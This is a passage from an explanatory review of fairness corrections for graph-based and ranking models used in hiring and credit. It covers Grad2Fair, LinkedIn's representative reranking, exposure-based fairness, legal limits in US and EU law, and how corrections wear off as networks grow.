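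Reweighting without edges was as accurate as the best version of the new filter, with a slightly smaller gap, and did better than the plain GCN on both measures. The margins of error on the gaps range from about 4 to 13 points, so these results do not establish which method is best. They do show that a simple correction to ordinary data can compete with the graph methods, at least on these datasets. Some of the edges in these datasets only connect people with similar records, so a graph may be more useful on a platform with real applications and contacts.

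The filtering and FairProp papers compare their methods only with other models that use the graph. Their results show that a platform already using a GNN could make it fairer, but not whether it should use a GNN rather than a model without the graph.

### Correcting a model without group labels

Most of these methods need data on each person's group, at least for training. *Grad2Fair* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, July 2026) presents a method that does not. It relies on the idea that a model makes different kinds of mistakes about different groups.

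The first stage trains a GNN mainly on the people it is most confident about, which exaggerates any shortcuts it has learned. For everyone this model gets wrong, the second stage calculates how strongly the error would respond to a small change in the person's features. It rescales these sensitivities to run from 0 to 1 and trains a new model in which each misclassified person has the weight

weight = 1 + λ × sensitivity

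Everyone else has a weight of 1. With λ = 10, the misclassified person with the highest sensitivity counts 11 times as much as someone the first model classified correctly.

For credit card users, Grad2Fair reduced a GCN's parity gap between age groups from 11.9 to 4.7 points (±4.6) and raised accuracy from 73.8% to 75.0%. On Pokec-n, the gap fell from 2.8 to 0.9 points, and accuracy fell from 68.6% to 67.2%. With GIN, another type of GNN, the method substantially reduced accuracy on the bail data. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the first stage could not distinguish people with confident predictions from people with uncertain ones, because the two groups had similar neighbourhoods in that dataset.

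The result for credit card users comes from a version without the first stage, which Zhu and colleagues left out because it made fairness and accuracy worse. A platform without group labels could not have checked the first stage's effect on fairness. Zhu and colleagues propose a measure of bias that does not need labels, based on the distance between peaks in the distribution of sensitivities. It tracked bias closely in simulated data, but among misclassified people in the real Pokec-z data, the two groups' distributions overlapped completely.

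Grad2Fair could reinforce discrimination if the labels are biased. Suppose Ana would have been a good supervisor, but an employer rejected her because she is a woman. If the first model predicts that she is suitable, Grad2Fair treats the prediction as an error and may give her case more weight, which would train the final model to repeat the employer's decision. The method is therefore safer when labels record outcomes such as loan defaults than when they record past hiring decisions.

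### Reordering recommendations

Engineers can also reorder a model's results without changing the model. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn did this for recruiters. The system calculates the shares of women and men among the candidates who match a search, and is designed to produce a similar mix at the top of the list.

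Their simplest algorithm fills the list from the top. If women are 30% of the matching candidates, the first k places should include at least 0.3 × k women, rounded down. That means at least one woman in the first four places, two in the first seven and three in the first ten. When a group is about to fall below its minimum, the algorithm picks that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that has not reached its maximum, which is the same figure rounded up.

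In an A/B test, the method nearly tripled the number of searches with representative results, with no significant change in business measures such as how many messages recruiters sent. LinkedIn then introduced it for all users of its recruiter search. This is much stronger evidence that the method is practical than a benchmark result would be, but the test did not measure interviews or hires. The method works with any ranking model, and the study does not show that it corrected a disparity caused by a GNN.

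The target also depends on which candidates match the search. If an earlier step excludes qualified women because they lack a job title that employers mostly gave to men, reordering the results does not add them back.

A balanced list can still give one group less attention. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) proposes dividing exposure, the attention that each position receives, between groups instead of dividing places. A common assumption is that position k has an exposure of 1 / log₂(k + 1). If five men fill the first five places and five women the next five, women have half the places but 35% of the exposure. Alternating women and men would bring the shares much closer to equal.

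#### Legal limits

FairProp and reordering by sex both require the system to use people's sex whenever it produces a list. Two people with identical profiles and connections could then receive different scores because one is a woman. FairDrop, FairGNN and reweighting use group membership only in training, so the finished model would treat these two people alike.

American law makes it important whether a method adjusts scores by group or uses groups only in training. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin when selecting candidates or referring them to employers. It is unclear whether a platform's matching score counts as such a test, but FairProp's correction is close to what the ban describes. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court also held that an employer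 may take race-based action to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable. Methods that use groups only in training are probably easier to defend, though an opponent could still argue that the employer designed the model to favour a group.

European law allows some positive action. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted a preference for women over equally qualified men where women are under-represented, as long as the preference is not automatic. Data protection law restricts the use of information on ethnicity, religion and health more tightly than information on sex or age. A platform may therefore be able to correct for sex but lack the data to correct for ethnicity.

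### When corrected recommendations become new edges

A correction can wear off as the network grows. Suppose engineers give everyone in the management example 15 same-sex neighbours out of 25, which brings the relative gap down to 0.5. Over the next few years, each person adds 25 contacts, and 80% of them are of the same sex, as before. People then have 35 same-sex neighbours out of 50, and the relative gap is

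(2 × 0.7 − 1) × √50 × 0.5 = 1.4

The platform would recommend 76% of men and 24% of women, almost the same as before the correction. Part of the increase comes from the larger number of neighbours.

Repeating the correction for every new list may not be enough either. In *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (2022), Akpinar, DiCiccio and colleagues simulated a people recommender that learns from the connections it creates. Common corrections that balanced exposure or benefits between groups looked fair in the aggregate but did not stop the bias from growing over time. Equal exposure leads to equal numbers of new contacts only if users accept both groups' requests equally often, and in the LinkedIn experiment users accepted fewer requests from Black profiles.

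The result depends on which ties people form next. If only half of the 25 new contacts in the example were of the same sex, the relative gap would fall to about 0.35 instead of rising to 1.4. A people recommender could suggest contacts across groups, as Dwork and colleagues propose, but users would still have to accept the suggestions.
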